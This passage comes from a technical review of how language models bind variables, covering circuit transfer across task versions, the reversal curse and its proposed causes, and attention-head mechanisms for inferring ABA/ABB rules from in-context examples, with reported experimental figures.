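Researchers can also compare the parts of a model that handle two versions of a task. A *circuit* is a small set of connections that reproduces most of the model's performance when the experimenter ablates everything else. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found circuits for several versions of a task, each with 5% of the model's connections, and tested each circuit on the other versions. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a fully ablated one.

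In one task, the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In another version, "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names. The figures in brackets are the scores of circuits found and tested on the same version.

| Model | Circuit for names, tested on letters | Circuit for letters, tested on names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
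| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |

Every circuit performed worse on the other version of the task than the circuit found on that version, by more than the variation expected from the choice of test sentences. The two circuits shared 30–39% of their combined connections, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same data. Each circuit still reproduced more than half of the full model's performance on the other version. The change may have affected more than the labels, because it also put the word "Person" before each letter. A model can also do this task by finding the name that occurs only once, without binding anyone to the role of giver or receiver.

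A closer test of binding used objects in boxes labelled with letters in one version and colours in the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit found on lettered boxes scored 0.73 on coloured boxes, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on coloured boxes. On lettered boxes, the coloured-box circuit scored 0.68 and the lettered-box circuit scored 0.65. The larger gap is close to the level of noise, so there is no clear sign that new labels required a different circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B, the measurements were too unstable for a comparison.

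Asking about a different box made more difference than relabelling the boxes. With eight boxes, the circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit for the last box scored 0.93 on them. The text, labels and format were the same in both cases. This agrees with the evidence that models treat the first and last items in a list differently from each other and from the items in the middle.

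A circuit that works on two versions of a task does not prove that the model uses one mechanism for both. When Rai and colleagues mixed questions about boxes with sums such as 10 + 50, they obtained a single circuit that did well on both, but most of its connections came from the separate circuits for the two tasks.

### Values, roles, formats and media

On this evidence, binding in current models is only partly domain-specific. The evidence for generality is strongest for *values*, at least familiar ones, since language models bind ordinary words in arbitrary new pairs. This ability isn't automatic, as CLIP apparently doesn't combine known colours and shapes by a general rule. Binding of entirely new values remains hard to test.

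There is only partial evidence that a binding method learned for some roles works for others. Feng and Steinhardt's tags transferred fairly well between topics, and the directions Cui and colleagues found for horizontal relations also helped with vertical ones. But all these relations are common in training data, so the experiments do not show that a model could bind by a relation it had never encountered.

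A binding method usually works despite a small change in format. Feng and Steinhardt's tags still worked when the sentences were reordered. In two models, Rai and colleagues' circuits for lists of boxes punctuated with commas also worked on lists with full stops, although the circuits for full stops did much worse on lists with commas. Neither study tested a change as large as moving from sentences to a table.

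None of these studies shows that a model which learned to bind only in text can bind in pictures. The small transformer in *Seeing to Generalize* was trained on both, as were the vision-language models. The models use locations in pictures and order in text, and they may have learned these two similar solutions separately. Rai and colleagues cite work by Yaniv Nikankin and others which found that vision-language models answer questions about text and pictures with largely separate circuits that have similar functions. A stricter experiment would teach a model to bind several objects in text but show it only one object per picture, and then test it on pictures with several.

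## The reversal curse: binding in facts learned during training

A model can also learn a binding during training and must then retrieve it from its weights. Suppose a language model trains on the sentence "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" until it reliably gives Mary's name when asked for Tom's wife. When asked who Mary Stone's husband is, it usually fails. Researchers call this failure the *reversal curse*. The same model answers correctly when the prompt contains the sentence.

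In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect by training GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description first, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1% of names. When the sentences put the name first, it gave the right description for 50.0% of names and the right name for 0.0% of descriptions. Using larger models, paraphrasing the facts and adding other facts stated in both orders did not help. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

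### Two proposed causes

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025; ICLR 2026), Boshi Wang and Huan Sun proposed that the reversal curse is a failure of binding and suggested two causes.

The first is *inconsistency*. When a model reads "Mary Stone" in a question, its lower layers build a vector for her from the tokens of her name. When it answers with her name, its upper layers form a vector that leads to those tokens. Nothing in the design of a transformer makes these two vectors match. Training on the sentence about Tom links Tom as subject to Mary as answer, but answering the reversed question requires a link from Mary as subject to Tom as answer. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a similar complaint about networks whose representations of John as agent and John as patient are unrelated.

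The second is *entanglement*, which means that learning about one person changes the representation of another. Suppose a layer builds each person's vector by adding up stored vectors for the parts of the name:

Mary Stone = v(Mary) + v(Stone)

Mary Jones = v(Mary) + v(Jones)

Training now has to move Mary Stone's vector in some direction g. It can do so only by changing the weights, so it adds ηg to both v(Mary) and v(Stone), where η is a small constant. Mary Stone moves by 2ηg, but Mary Jones also moves by ηg, although the training sentence was not about her. More generally, if α and β list how strongly the two names activate the layer's units, then

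change in Mary Stone = η[(α · α)g + (α · β)h]

where h is the change that training calls for in Mary Jones. The second term is zero only if the activations don't overlap or Mary Jones needs no change. Overlapping role vectors caused similar interference in Smolensky's tensor products, but there it affected retrieval rather than learning.

### Testing the two causes

Wang and Sun first represented each invented person with a single learned vector instead of a name, and trained ordinary transformers on six pairs of inverse relations, such as husband and wife. The training data contained both directions of every fact for some people but only one direction for others. They then tested the transformers on the missing directions. The transformers did well, so neither their architecture nor next-token prediction prevents them from learning reversal.

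The researchers then gave each person a two-token name, and each token also appeared in the names of nine other people. Ordinary transformers now failed completely, whatever their depth.

To make the representations consistent, Wang and Sun used a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A recognition module turns each name into a vector. A semantic module receives the vectors for Tom Smith and "wife" and learns to output the vector that the recognition module produces for Mary Stone, instead of the tokens of her name. The same vector therefore represents Mary whether she is the subject or the answer.

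The scores below, except for the 0.0%, are mean reciprocal ranks, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. The score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. All the models trained on data about 50,000 people whose facts appeared in both directions.

| Model | Input | Score on reversed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | one vector per person | 0.94–0.95 |
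| Ordinary transformer | names | 0.0% correct |
| JEPA, 1 recognition and 1 semantic layer | names | 0.86 |
| JEPA, 1 recognition and 6 semantic layers | names | 0.57 |
| JEPA, 3 recognition and 18 semantic layers | names | 0.23 |

The decline in deeper models fits the idea of entanglement, because interference should build up from layer to layer. More direct evidence came from varying how many people shared each part of a name. When 20 people shared each part, the scores of deeper models fell almost to zero. Making the layers wider helped a little. Replacing part of the recognition module with a *memory layer*, a very wide layer in which each name activates only a few units, helped much more. A module of ordinary layers with almost as many parameters did worse, so the benefit did not come from size. Adding memory layers to an ordinary transformer did not help, which suggests that separating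 people is useful only once their representations are consistent.

These experiments show that a network can learn reversal once its designers remove both proposed causes. They are weaker evidence about why ordinary language models fail. JEPA makes the model's vectors consistent, but it also changes what the model learns to predict. The memory layer in effect gives each name its own vector again, as in the version without names. Wang and Sun acknowledge that they had to specify where in the network a concept's vector would be, and that the memory layer would hinder the model if one person had two names. They also did not compare the subject and answer vectors inside a pretrained language model.

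The same design could also store variables in its weights. After learning "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", a model should be able to output 8 when asked for the value of Z. This requires a reversal, because the third statement puts the sum before Z, but the model has to start from Z to find its value. JEPA with a memory layer scored 0.718 on such problems, and models that predicted tokens failed.

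### One-directional training and one-directional data

A simpler explanation is the training objective. Next-token prediction on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B from A, but not A from B. In 2024, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved for a simplified one-layer transformer that such training strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which is trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%.

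Another explanation is that many facts appear in the training data in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argued in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that this is true of rare facts even in datasets of trillions of tokens. They also trained models on reversed text, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

Yihua Zhu, Qianying Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested the effect of a fact's order separately from the meaning of its relation. Small models that had learned that A is the father of B could often answer "Who is the son of A?", which requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B. They did much worse on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the same relation in the opposite order. The gap disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text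 stated in both orders. The researchers concluded that the models fail because of the order, not because they can't handle inverse relations. This does not rule out inconsistency, which would also make questions harder when the subject and answer change places.

Training on both orders should help under any of these explanations, so an improvement wouldn't distinguish between them. A better test keeps the objective and the order of the facts fixed and changes only how the network represents the items. If reversal then improves, one-directional training and data can't be the whole explanation.

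Jeon, Shin and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026). Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. The researchers trained one-layer versions on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its uppercase partner, then tested whether the models could fill in the lowercase letter when it came after the uppercase one. They varied only how the models encoded position. For sequences of ten tokens, accuracy was 11.5% when the model added a learned position vector to each token. It was 43.1% and 99.8% with two methods in which position affects only attention, so a token contributes the same content wherever it occurs. All three models scored at least 98% in the original order. Consistent representations therefore matter in this model, but the experiment tested consistency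 across positions, not between subject and answer.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept next-token prediction and added sentences that contain no reversed facts. A simplified case with one couple shows why this could work. Let each row of a table contain the weights from one person to each possible answer:

```
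           Alice   Bob
Alice        1      1
Bob          x      1
```

The fact that Alice's husband is Bob sets the top right entry of the table to 1. Sentences such as "The name of Bob is Bob" set the diagonal entries to 1. No sentence determines x, the link from Bob to Alice. In the setting analysed, training favours the table with the smallest *nuclear norm*, a measure of its complexity. For x up to 1, the norm is √(4 + (1 − x)²), which is smallest when x = 1, so the simplest table includes the reversed link. Without the diagonal entries, the simplest table has x = 0.

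In a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on reversed questions from about 0 to 50%. It worked only when the sentence for the first person was the more roundabout "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but 10% when they were three tokens long. This fits Wang and Sun's account, since a model must assemble a longer name from several tokens. However, longer names also give the model more chances to make a mistake.

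A model that answers reversed questions correctly may still store each direction of a fact separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained BERT to fill in hidden words, and it correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about invented celebrities. When they never hid the first item in a fact during training, accuracy fell to 0%. The vectors for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, and a linear probe detected no distinctive relation between them. The model had apparently stored the two directions separately, although these tests could have missed a more complex connection.

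Each explanation may be partly right. One-directional training creates little pressure for a model to connect its two representations of Mary Stone, and the model's architecture affects whether they become connected anyway. A more decisive experiment would align these representations in a pretrained model, without training it on reversed facts or changing its objective, and then test whether the model could name her husband.

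### How recent models do

The gap is much smaller in more recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked which facts each model could reproduce in their original context, then asked about those facts in both directions. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse, a gap of about 9 percentage points. With reasoning, the gap shrank to 2 points.

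These figures may understate the problem, because training text often states well-known facts in both orders. A model could also use reasoning to list possible answers and check each one in the original direction.

The reversed direction was no harder in multiple-choice questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. However, if Tom Smith is among the options for Mary Stone's husband, a model can find the answer by recalling Tom's wife, without having learned a link from Mary to Tom.

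### Binding in the prompt and in the weights

When the prompt contains "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", both names have their own vectors, and attention heads can use order tags or pointers to get from one to the other. The question comes after both names, so the model can search in either direction and copy the answer. When the fact exists only in the weights and the question is who Mary Stone's husband is, the text has no "Tom Smith" to copy. The model must get to his name from the vector for hers, and it may have learned only to go from his name to hers. Answering correctly when the fact is in the prompt therefore doesn't show that the model represents Mary the same way when it reads her name as when it produces it. Jackendoff required working memory and long-term memory to contain the same structure, but here the two seem to differ.

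A model can have trouble retrieving a fact stored in its weights even when the prompt keeps the fact's original order. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small model the same invented capitals, using only sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". One copy had earlier learned other capitals in five formats, the other only as statements. Both completed the new sentences almost perfectly. Given "- Capital of X:", a format that neither had trained on, the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second never was. When the researchers replaced the second copy's vector just before the answer with the one from the full sentence, its accuracy rose to 96.3%, so it had learned the capitals but could not retrieve them from the new format.

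A model may also have a usable representation of something in the wrong layer. Lu Dai, Ziyang Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained models on new facts until they could recall at least 97% of them. The models then answered only 5–18% of questions that combined two facts, such as which drug targets the gene that is expressed in embryos. Copying the vector of the first item from one layer to another within the model multiplied accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. These gains are an upper limit, because the researchers used the layers that worked best. But the copying added no new information, so the facts must have been available in a form that later steps could not use.

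One way around these problems is to put the learned fact back into the prompt. *Latent learning* (2025) proposes that AI systems store past experiences separately and retrieve relevant ones when needed, much as people recall particular events. A text search could find the sentence about Tom Smith and Mary Stone using either name, and the model could then bind the two names in the prompt.

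## Inferring a rule from a few examples: the ABA and ABB task

When a prompt contains "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the binding is already there to find. A prompt that contains only worked examples leaves the model to infer what the variables are. Researchers have studied this most closely with a text version of the patterns that Marcus and his colleagues played to infants:

```
fog ^ lamp ^ fog
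jury ^ seven ^ jury
pine ^ ox ^
```

The first two lines are complete examples, so this is a 2-shot prompt. In both, the third word repeats the first, so the rule is ABA and the missing word is "pine". If the examples had been "fog ^ lamp ^ lamp" and "jury ^ seven ^ seven", the rule would have been ABB and the answer "ox". No word appears in more than one line and the words are unrelated, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

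In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-70B on 2,000 prompts of this kind, made from random tokens. Given two examples, the model answered correctly 95% of the time. The combinations were almost certainly new to the model, but the tokens came from its vocabulary. In that respect, the test was easier than the one Marcus set for early networks, where the units for the new words had never been active in training.

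### Three stages from examples to answer

Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention heads in Llama, which work one after another.

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, act at the last word of each example. At the second "fog", such a head finds the first "fog". It then copies mainly that word's place in the line and not the word itself. The result marks the last word as an instance of variable A, whatever the word happens to be.
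2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the missing word. They attend to the last word of each example and copy its variable. Their output amounts to a prediction that an A comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, dereference the variable. They use A to find "pine" in the unfinished line and copy it.

The first stage does what the Abstractor does by design, but here it emerged from ordinary training. The third stage works only if the model has already bound A to "pine". Yang and colleagues assume that the model does this by adding a tag to the word's vector, as Feng and Steinhardt proposed. They did not test this assumption directly, although the retrieval heads' keys in the unfinished line contained information about the variable.

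In this task, A means little more than "the first word in the line" and B "the second word in the line", so the variables closely resemble the order tags that models use for lists of names and foods. A further test with four-word rules such as AABA and ABCB supports this comparison, because the keys and queries of the symbolic induction heads reflected a word's place in its line more than the variable that came before it.

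### Telling a variable from a word

Suppose an experimenter copies a head's output from one prompt into another and the answer changes from "pine" to "ox". The copied state might have contained the variable B, or it might just have contained the word "ox". Yang and colleagues separated these possibilities with pairs of prompts. The prompt above receives the copied state, and one of these supplies it:

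```
same answer, other variable     same rule, other answer
lamp ^ fog ^ fog                fog ^ lamp ^ fog
seven ^ jury ^ jury             jury ^ seven ^ jury
ox ^ pine ^                     ox ^ pine ^
```

The answer to the prompt on the left is still "pine", but "pine" is now B. The prompt on the right keeps the ABA rule but swaps the last two words, so its answer is "ox".

| What the copied state contains | New answer, copying from the left | New answer, copying from the right |
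|---|---|---|
| The variable | ox | pine |
| The word | pine | ox |

The researchers gave each head a score for how far it pushed the model towards the new answer. They used *logits*, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities:

score = (logit of "ox" − logit of "pine") after copying − (logit of "ox" − logit of "pine") before copying

If the model favours "pine" by 4 before copying and by only 1 afterwards, the score is −1 − (−4) = 3.

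States that carried the variable appeared at the last word of each example in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. States that carried the word appeared at the end of the prompt in later layers. The three-stage account predicts this order. Only a small share of the heads had scores clearly above zero. These heads also attended mostly to the expected positions, and their attention was more focused in the second example than in the first.

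Yang and colleagues then ablated the heads of each kind, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero for all three kinds. When they ablated random heads, or low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of the model's 5,120 heads to lower the probability as much. The model therefore needs these heads for the task, and the patching shows what they contribute.

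### Induction heads and function vectors

Researchers already knew of two kinds of head that might have explained these results. An ordinary *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. After "Mary Stone", for example, it would favour "Stone" the next time "Mary" appears. This does not help at the end of the unfinished line, because "pine" and "ox" have not occurred before that line.

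The other candidates are the heads that produce *function vectors*, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in 2024. To make a function vector, researchers average the output of each of certain heads over many prompts that contain worked examples of a task, then add up the averages. When they add this vector to the model's state on a prompt with no examples, the model often performs the task.

Yang and colleagues compared every head's score for symbolic induction with its scores for ordinary induction and function vectors. The correlation was 0.13 with ordinary induction and 0.82 with function vectors (0.11 and 0.86 in a later version of the paper). They concluded that symbolic induction heads are separate from ordinary induction heads but essentially the same as the heads that produce function vectors. However, most heads score close to zero on both measures, so a few strong heads can produce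 a correlation of 0.82. The correlation also doesn't show that a function vector can replace a symbolic induction head. Testing that requires an intervention.

Symbol abstraction heads also contribute to this. When the researchers measured function-vector scores at the last word of each example instead of at the end of the prompt, the scores correlated with symbol abstraction (0.47) but hardly with symbolic induction (0.06). The model seems to form a description of the rule for each example and then combine the descriptions at the end.

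### Other models and harder analogies

In their ICML paper, Yang and colleagues extended the study to 13 models from four families. With ten examples, all the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect, and all had the three kinds of heads in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had symbolic induction and retrieval heads but very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA prompts, and none for ABB. Perhaps GPT-2 fails because it lacks the first stage, but it is also older and smaller than the other models, which could explain the failure instead.

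The researchers also tried two kinds of analogy that the model cannot complete by copying. In one, [i j k] becomes [i j l], and the model has to advance the last letter of another group in the same way. In Llama-3.1-70B, retrieval heads seem to fetch the original letter first, and feedforward layers then change it. The other kind used antonyms, such as "rich : poor", and synonyms. The three stages appeared in both kinds, although not always in the same heads. The scores of symbolic induction heads for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63. These tasks may therefore share a division of labour between early, middle and late layers, with different heads handling different relations.

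### Variables that keep traces of their words

A pure variable would look the same whichever word it stood for. To test whether the heads' outputs meet this standard, Yang and colleagues compared them across prompts in which they varied the words and the variables separately. The outputs of the first two kinds of heads were similar mainly when the variable was the same. But they were also somewhat more similar when the word was the same, so they still carried some information about the word. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues write that these outputs do not represent "perfectly abstract variables", and that the model probably carries out the three stages only approximately.

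The extra information would be harmless if later heads read only the part of the vector that contains the variable. Results from a probe support this possibility. The researchers trained it to tell A from B using one set of tokens, and when they tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens, it was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads.

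The probe shows that such a part exists, but not that the model relies on it alone. If later heads also respond to the leftover word information, the model should apply the rule better to some words than to others. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could cause "content effects", in which language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is identical.

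Whether these variables count as symbols depends on how strict the definition is. They work for almost any familiar token and, like order tags, point to a word elsewhere in the prompt. But unlike memory addresses, they keep traces of particular words. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, a representation of A that changes with A's value is at best an approximate symbol. The approximation is still good enough for 95% accuracy in completing these lines.

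### How evidence from examples should add up

An ideal learner's confidence in a rule should grow with each example in a way that one can calculate. Suppose the learner knows that the rule is either ABA or ABB and considers both equally likely. It also assumes that an example follows the true rule with probability 0.9 and the other rule with probability 0.1. An ABA example is then nine times as likely if the rule is ABA:

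new odds = old odds × 0.9/0.1 = old odds × 9

One example raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. A second multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 81:1, or almost 99%. If the learner assumed that examples never break the rule, one example would be enough.

A language model starts with much less information, because nobody tells it that there are only two possible rules, or any rule at all. After "fog ^ lamp ^ fog", the next line might end by repeating its own first word, it might end with "fog" because every line does, or the lines might have no pattern. These possibilities share the initial probability, so ABA starts far below 50%.

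Suppose it starts at 1 to 1,000 against all the alternatives together, and each example still multiplies the odds by 9.

| Examples | Odds for ABA, two known rules | Odds for ABA, many possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 81 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 6,561 to 1 | about 7 to 1 |
| 6 | 531,441 to 1 | about 531 to 1 |

The second learner needs four examples before ABA becomes the most likely answer, and six to exceed the odds of 81 to 1 that the first learner reached with two. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, and a constant factor of 9 is a simplification. If the third word were chosen at random from tens of thousands of tokens, it would very rarely repeat the first, so one example should nearly rule out random choice. But the rule "every line ends in fog" fits the first example as well as ABA does, so only the second example can count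 against it.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed a formula of this type for language models. For N examples that all fit a rule, it is

log odds = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b represents the starting odds and γ the strength of the evidence. If α is 0, every example multiplies the odds by the same factor, as in the table. If α is between 0 and 1, later examples add less than earlier ones. With α = 0.5, four examples count only twice as much as one. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence adds up this slowly, but in tasks other than ABA and ABB.

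### From one example to ten

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) measured how the three stages change as a prompt gets more examples, mainly in Gemma 2-2B, which needs more examples than Llama-3.1-70B. On ABA prompts, Gemma scored 17% with one example, 93% with four and 99% with ten.

Without any examples, Gemma rarely gave an answer that fit either rule. Given only "pine ^ ox ^", it answered "pine" about 1% of the time and "ox" about 8% of the time. A learner that already knew the two rules would have scored 50% by guessing between them, so Gemma resembles the second learner in the table.

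Its progress also slowed roughly as the formula allows. Expressed as odds, accuracy rose by a factor of about 4 per example between one and four examples, but only by about 1.4 per example between four and ten. These figures are a loose guide at best, because accuracy is the share of prompts the model gets right, not its confidence on any one of them, and it has little room to grow near 100%.

Wessel used Yang and colleagues' paired prompts to score the heads for each number of examples. Each score below is for one head, averaged over the two rules.

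| Head | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, symbol abstraction | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.73 | 2.07 |
| Gemma 2-2B, symbolic induction | 1.40 | 2.73 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
| Gemma 2-2B, retrieval | 0.82 | 2.48 | 3.94 | 6.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, symbolic induction | 1.47 | 2.55 | 4.60 | 6.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, symbolic induction | 2.20 | 3.51 | 2.59 | 1.67 |

The difference between two answers' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them, so these scores are in the same units as Bigelow and colleagues' formula. The score of Gemma's strongest symbolic induction head grew by about 1.3 to 1.5 per example up to four examples and by about 0.5 per example after that. On ABB prompts alone, it grew eightfold from one example to ten. One would expect this pattern from a component that adds up evidence and gives later examples less weight.

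The leading heads also stayed much the same. In Gemma, four of the top five symbolic induction heads were the same at every number of examples, as were three of the top five heads in each of the other stages. Llama was similar. Wessel found no point at which a new stage suddenly appeared or the model switched methods.

Qwen fits this description less well. Only one of its top five symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five throughout, and that head's score fell after two examples. The computation may have spread over more heads as the prompt grew. Wessel attributes most of the changes to heads swapping ranks near the top, since the overlap was greater among the top ten.

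The scores from short prompts are also limited because Wessel calculated them only from prompts that the models answered correctly, which were a small minority for Gemma with one ABA example. They show that the model uses the same heads when it succeeds, but not what happens when it fails.

### Inserting 10-shot activations into shorter prompts

Patching can show whether a weak signal causes the failures. Wessel ran a model on a prompt with ten examples, then copied the output of selected heads into a run with only the last of those examples, so the words matched. The table gives accuracy on 200 ABA prompts, including any the model had answered correctly before patching.

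| Heads copied from the 10-shot run | Gemma 2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| Symbol abstraction | 19.5% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| Symbolic induction | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Symbolic induction, from a prompt with different words | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| Retrieval | 67.0% | 84.5% | 86.0% |
| All three kinds | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Random other heads | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |

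Copying the outputs of all three kinds of heads raised Gemma's accuracy from 17% to 88%, so the rest of the model can use the stronger signal even when the prompt has only one example. But part of this gain may have come from copying the answer itself, because the retrieval heads in the 10-shot run have already fetched the missing word. Wessel points out that copying only the retrieval heads' outputs was less effective than copying all three kinds, which shows that the earlier stages contribute, but not how much of the 88% is due to them.

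The test with different words is cleaner because the copied state can't contain the right answer, only the rule and words that don't occur in the new prompt. Llama did exactly as well with different words as with the same ones. With different words, Gemma got 69% of the gain it got with the same words, and Qwen got 52%. These results go further than Yang and colleagues' probe because they show that the models can use the part of the signal that doesn't depend on the words. The smaller gains in Gemma and Qwen suggest that their symbolic induction heads also carry something specific to the words, although it may be the answer itself.

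The row for symbol abstraction heads complicates the calculation with odds. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in Llama and 30 in Qwen when the state at the prompt's only example was taken from a run where nine other examples came before it. Earlier examples apparently help these models recognise the pattern in a later one, which would mean that the models don't just add up independent evidence from each example at the end. Llama-3.1-70B's sharper attention in the second example fits this.

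Wessel also removed the examples, leaving only the unfinished line. Symbol abstraction heads operate on complete lines, so the experiment used only the other two kinds of head.

| Heads copied from the 10-shot run | Gemma 2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Symbolic induction | 31.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% |
| Symbolic induction, from a prompt with different words | 23.0% | 38.5% | 1.0% |
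| Retrieval | 17.5% | 48.0% | 15.5% |
| Both kinds | 56.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |
| Random other heads | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Copying the state of 16 of Gemma's 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Given the same unfinished line, the model tended to repeat the first word when the copied state came from ABA examples and the second when it came from ABB examples. When the state came from symbolic induction heads in a prompt with different words, again the cleanest case, the effect was smaller but still clear in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen, the same edit had almost no effect for ABA but raised accuracy for ABB from 2.5% to 26.5%.

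### Supplying the rule as a function vector

Testing with a function vector doesn't require a matching 10-shot prompt for each question. Wessel made one vector for each rule by averaging the outputs of 29 heads over many 10-shot prompts, which mostly cancelled out the individual words. Wessel then added the vector to Gemma's state at layer 12 on prompts with no examples, with or without ablating one of the later stages.

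| Edit | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Function vector | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads ablated | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads ablated | 13.0% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% | 0.5% |

For ABB, the vector worked just as well without the symbolic induction heads, so it could fully replace their output. For ABA, it could only partly replace it. The vector had little effect without the retrieval heads, which makes sense if it specifies which variable comes next but cannot supply the word. These results provide causal evidence, which the correlation of 0.82 did not.

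However, the vector had to be made much stronger to have a large effect, and the figures in the table come from multiplying it by 25. At its original strength, it raised accuracy on ABA prompts only from 1% to 2%. Multiplying it by 10 raised accuracy to 55%, but at 100 times, accuracy fell back to 21.5%. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma's later layers can carry out the rule when a large enough vector in the right direction is added, but not that a normal 10-shot prompt works by adding this one vector at this one layer.

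### Strengthening a circuit or inferring a rule

Wessel concludes that examples strengthen a circuit already in the weights, rather than specifying a new computation for the model to construct. Part of this is true of any in-context learning, which can only use heads that already exist. The more informative finding is that, at least in Gemma and Llama, the model uses the same heads with one example as with ten. It could have used one set of heads for a quick guess and another once it had enough examples.

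The tests without examples skip the step in which the model infers the rule, because the experimenter supplies the result from a run where the model had already done so. They show that Gemma can apply ABA or ABB once it has the right signal, but not how it identifies the rule. To study that step, Yang and colleagues changed the variables at the last words of the examples, which pushed the model towards the answer under the other rule. The choice of rule therefore depends on the relations that the model detects in the examples.

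On this evidence, the amplification and inference descriptions are compatible. Symbol abstraction heads detect a relation in each example, and symbolic induction heads combine the results into a signal that grows with the number of examples. This amplification can also be described as statistical inference, because the growing signal shifts the odds between the rules. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, examples are likewise evidence, and a vector that an experimenter adds to the model's state changes the starting odds.

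The harder question is whether a model can infer a rule that is new to it. ABA and ABB are simple repetition patterns, and training text must contain many lists and tables with similar ones, so the model might be choosing between two rules it already has. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (Al-Saeedi and Härmä, 2025) showed, using small transformers trained from scratch, that a fixed circuit can do more than choose between known rules. The patterns had eight places and three variables, such as AABBCCAC, which could become 33117737 or 66227767. Each prompt contained four versions of one pattern with different digits. The researchers held out a fifth of their 1,806 patterns from training and tested the models on those.

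Five models with three layers predicted the last digit of the fourth version correctly at least 98% of the time. Models with two layers ranged from 60% to 100%, and those with one layer failed. In the successful models, one head attended from each position in the later versions to the position in the first version that corresponded to the next digit. The same head worked for patterns that were absent from training, so a circuit learned in training can apply a rule that first appears in the prompt.

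This setting was in some ways easier than ordinary text because all the digits were familiar and every version had the same length, so the head could find the corresponding place by attending a fixed distance back. The prompts that Yang and colleagues and Wessel used were just as regular. Wessel found a similar growth in signal when Gemma completed letter patterns such as [a b c] → [a b d], with the same leading heads in the last two stages but different ones in the first. Wessel did not patch from longer prompts into shorter ones in that experiment, and it is still unknown whether the account extends to rules with richer hidden structure.

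### When the format changes

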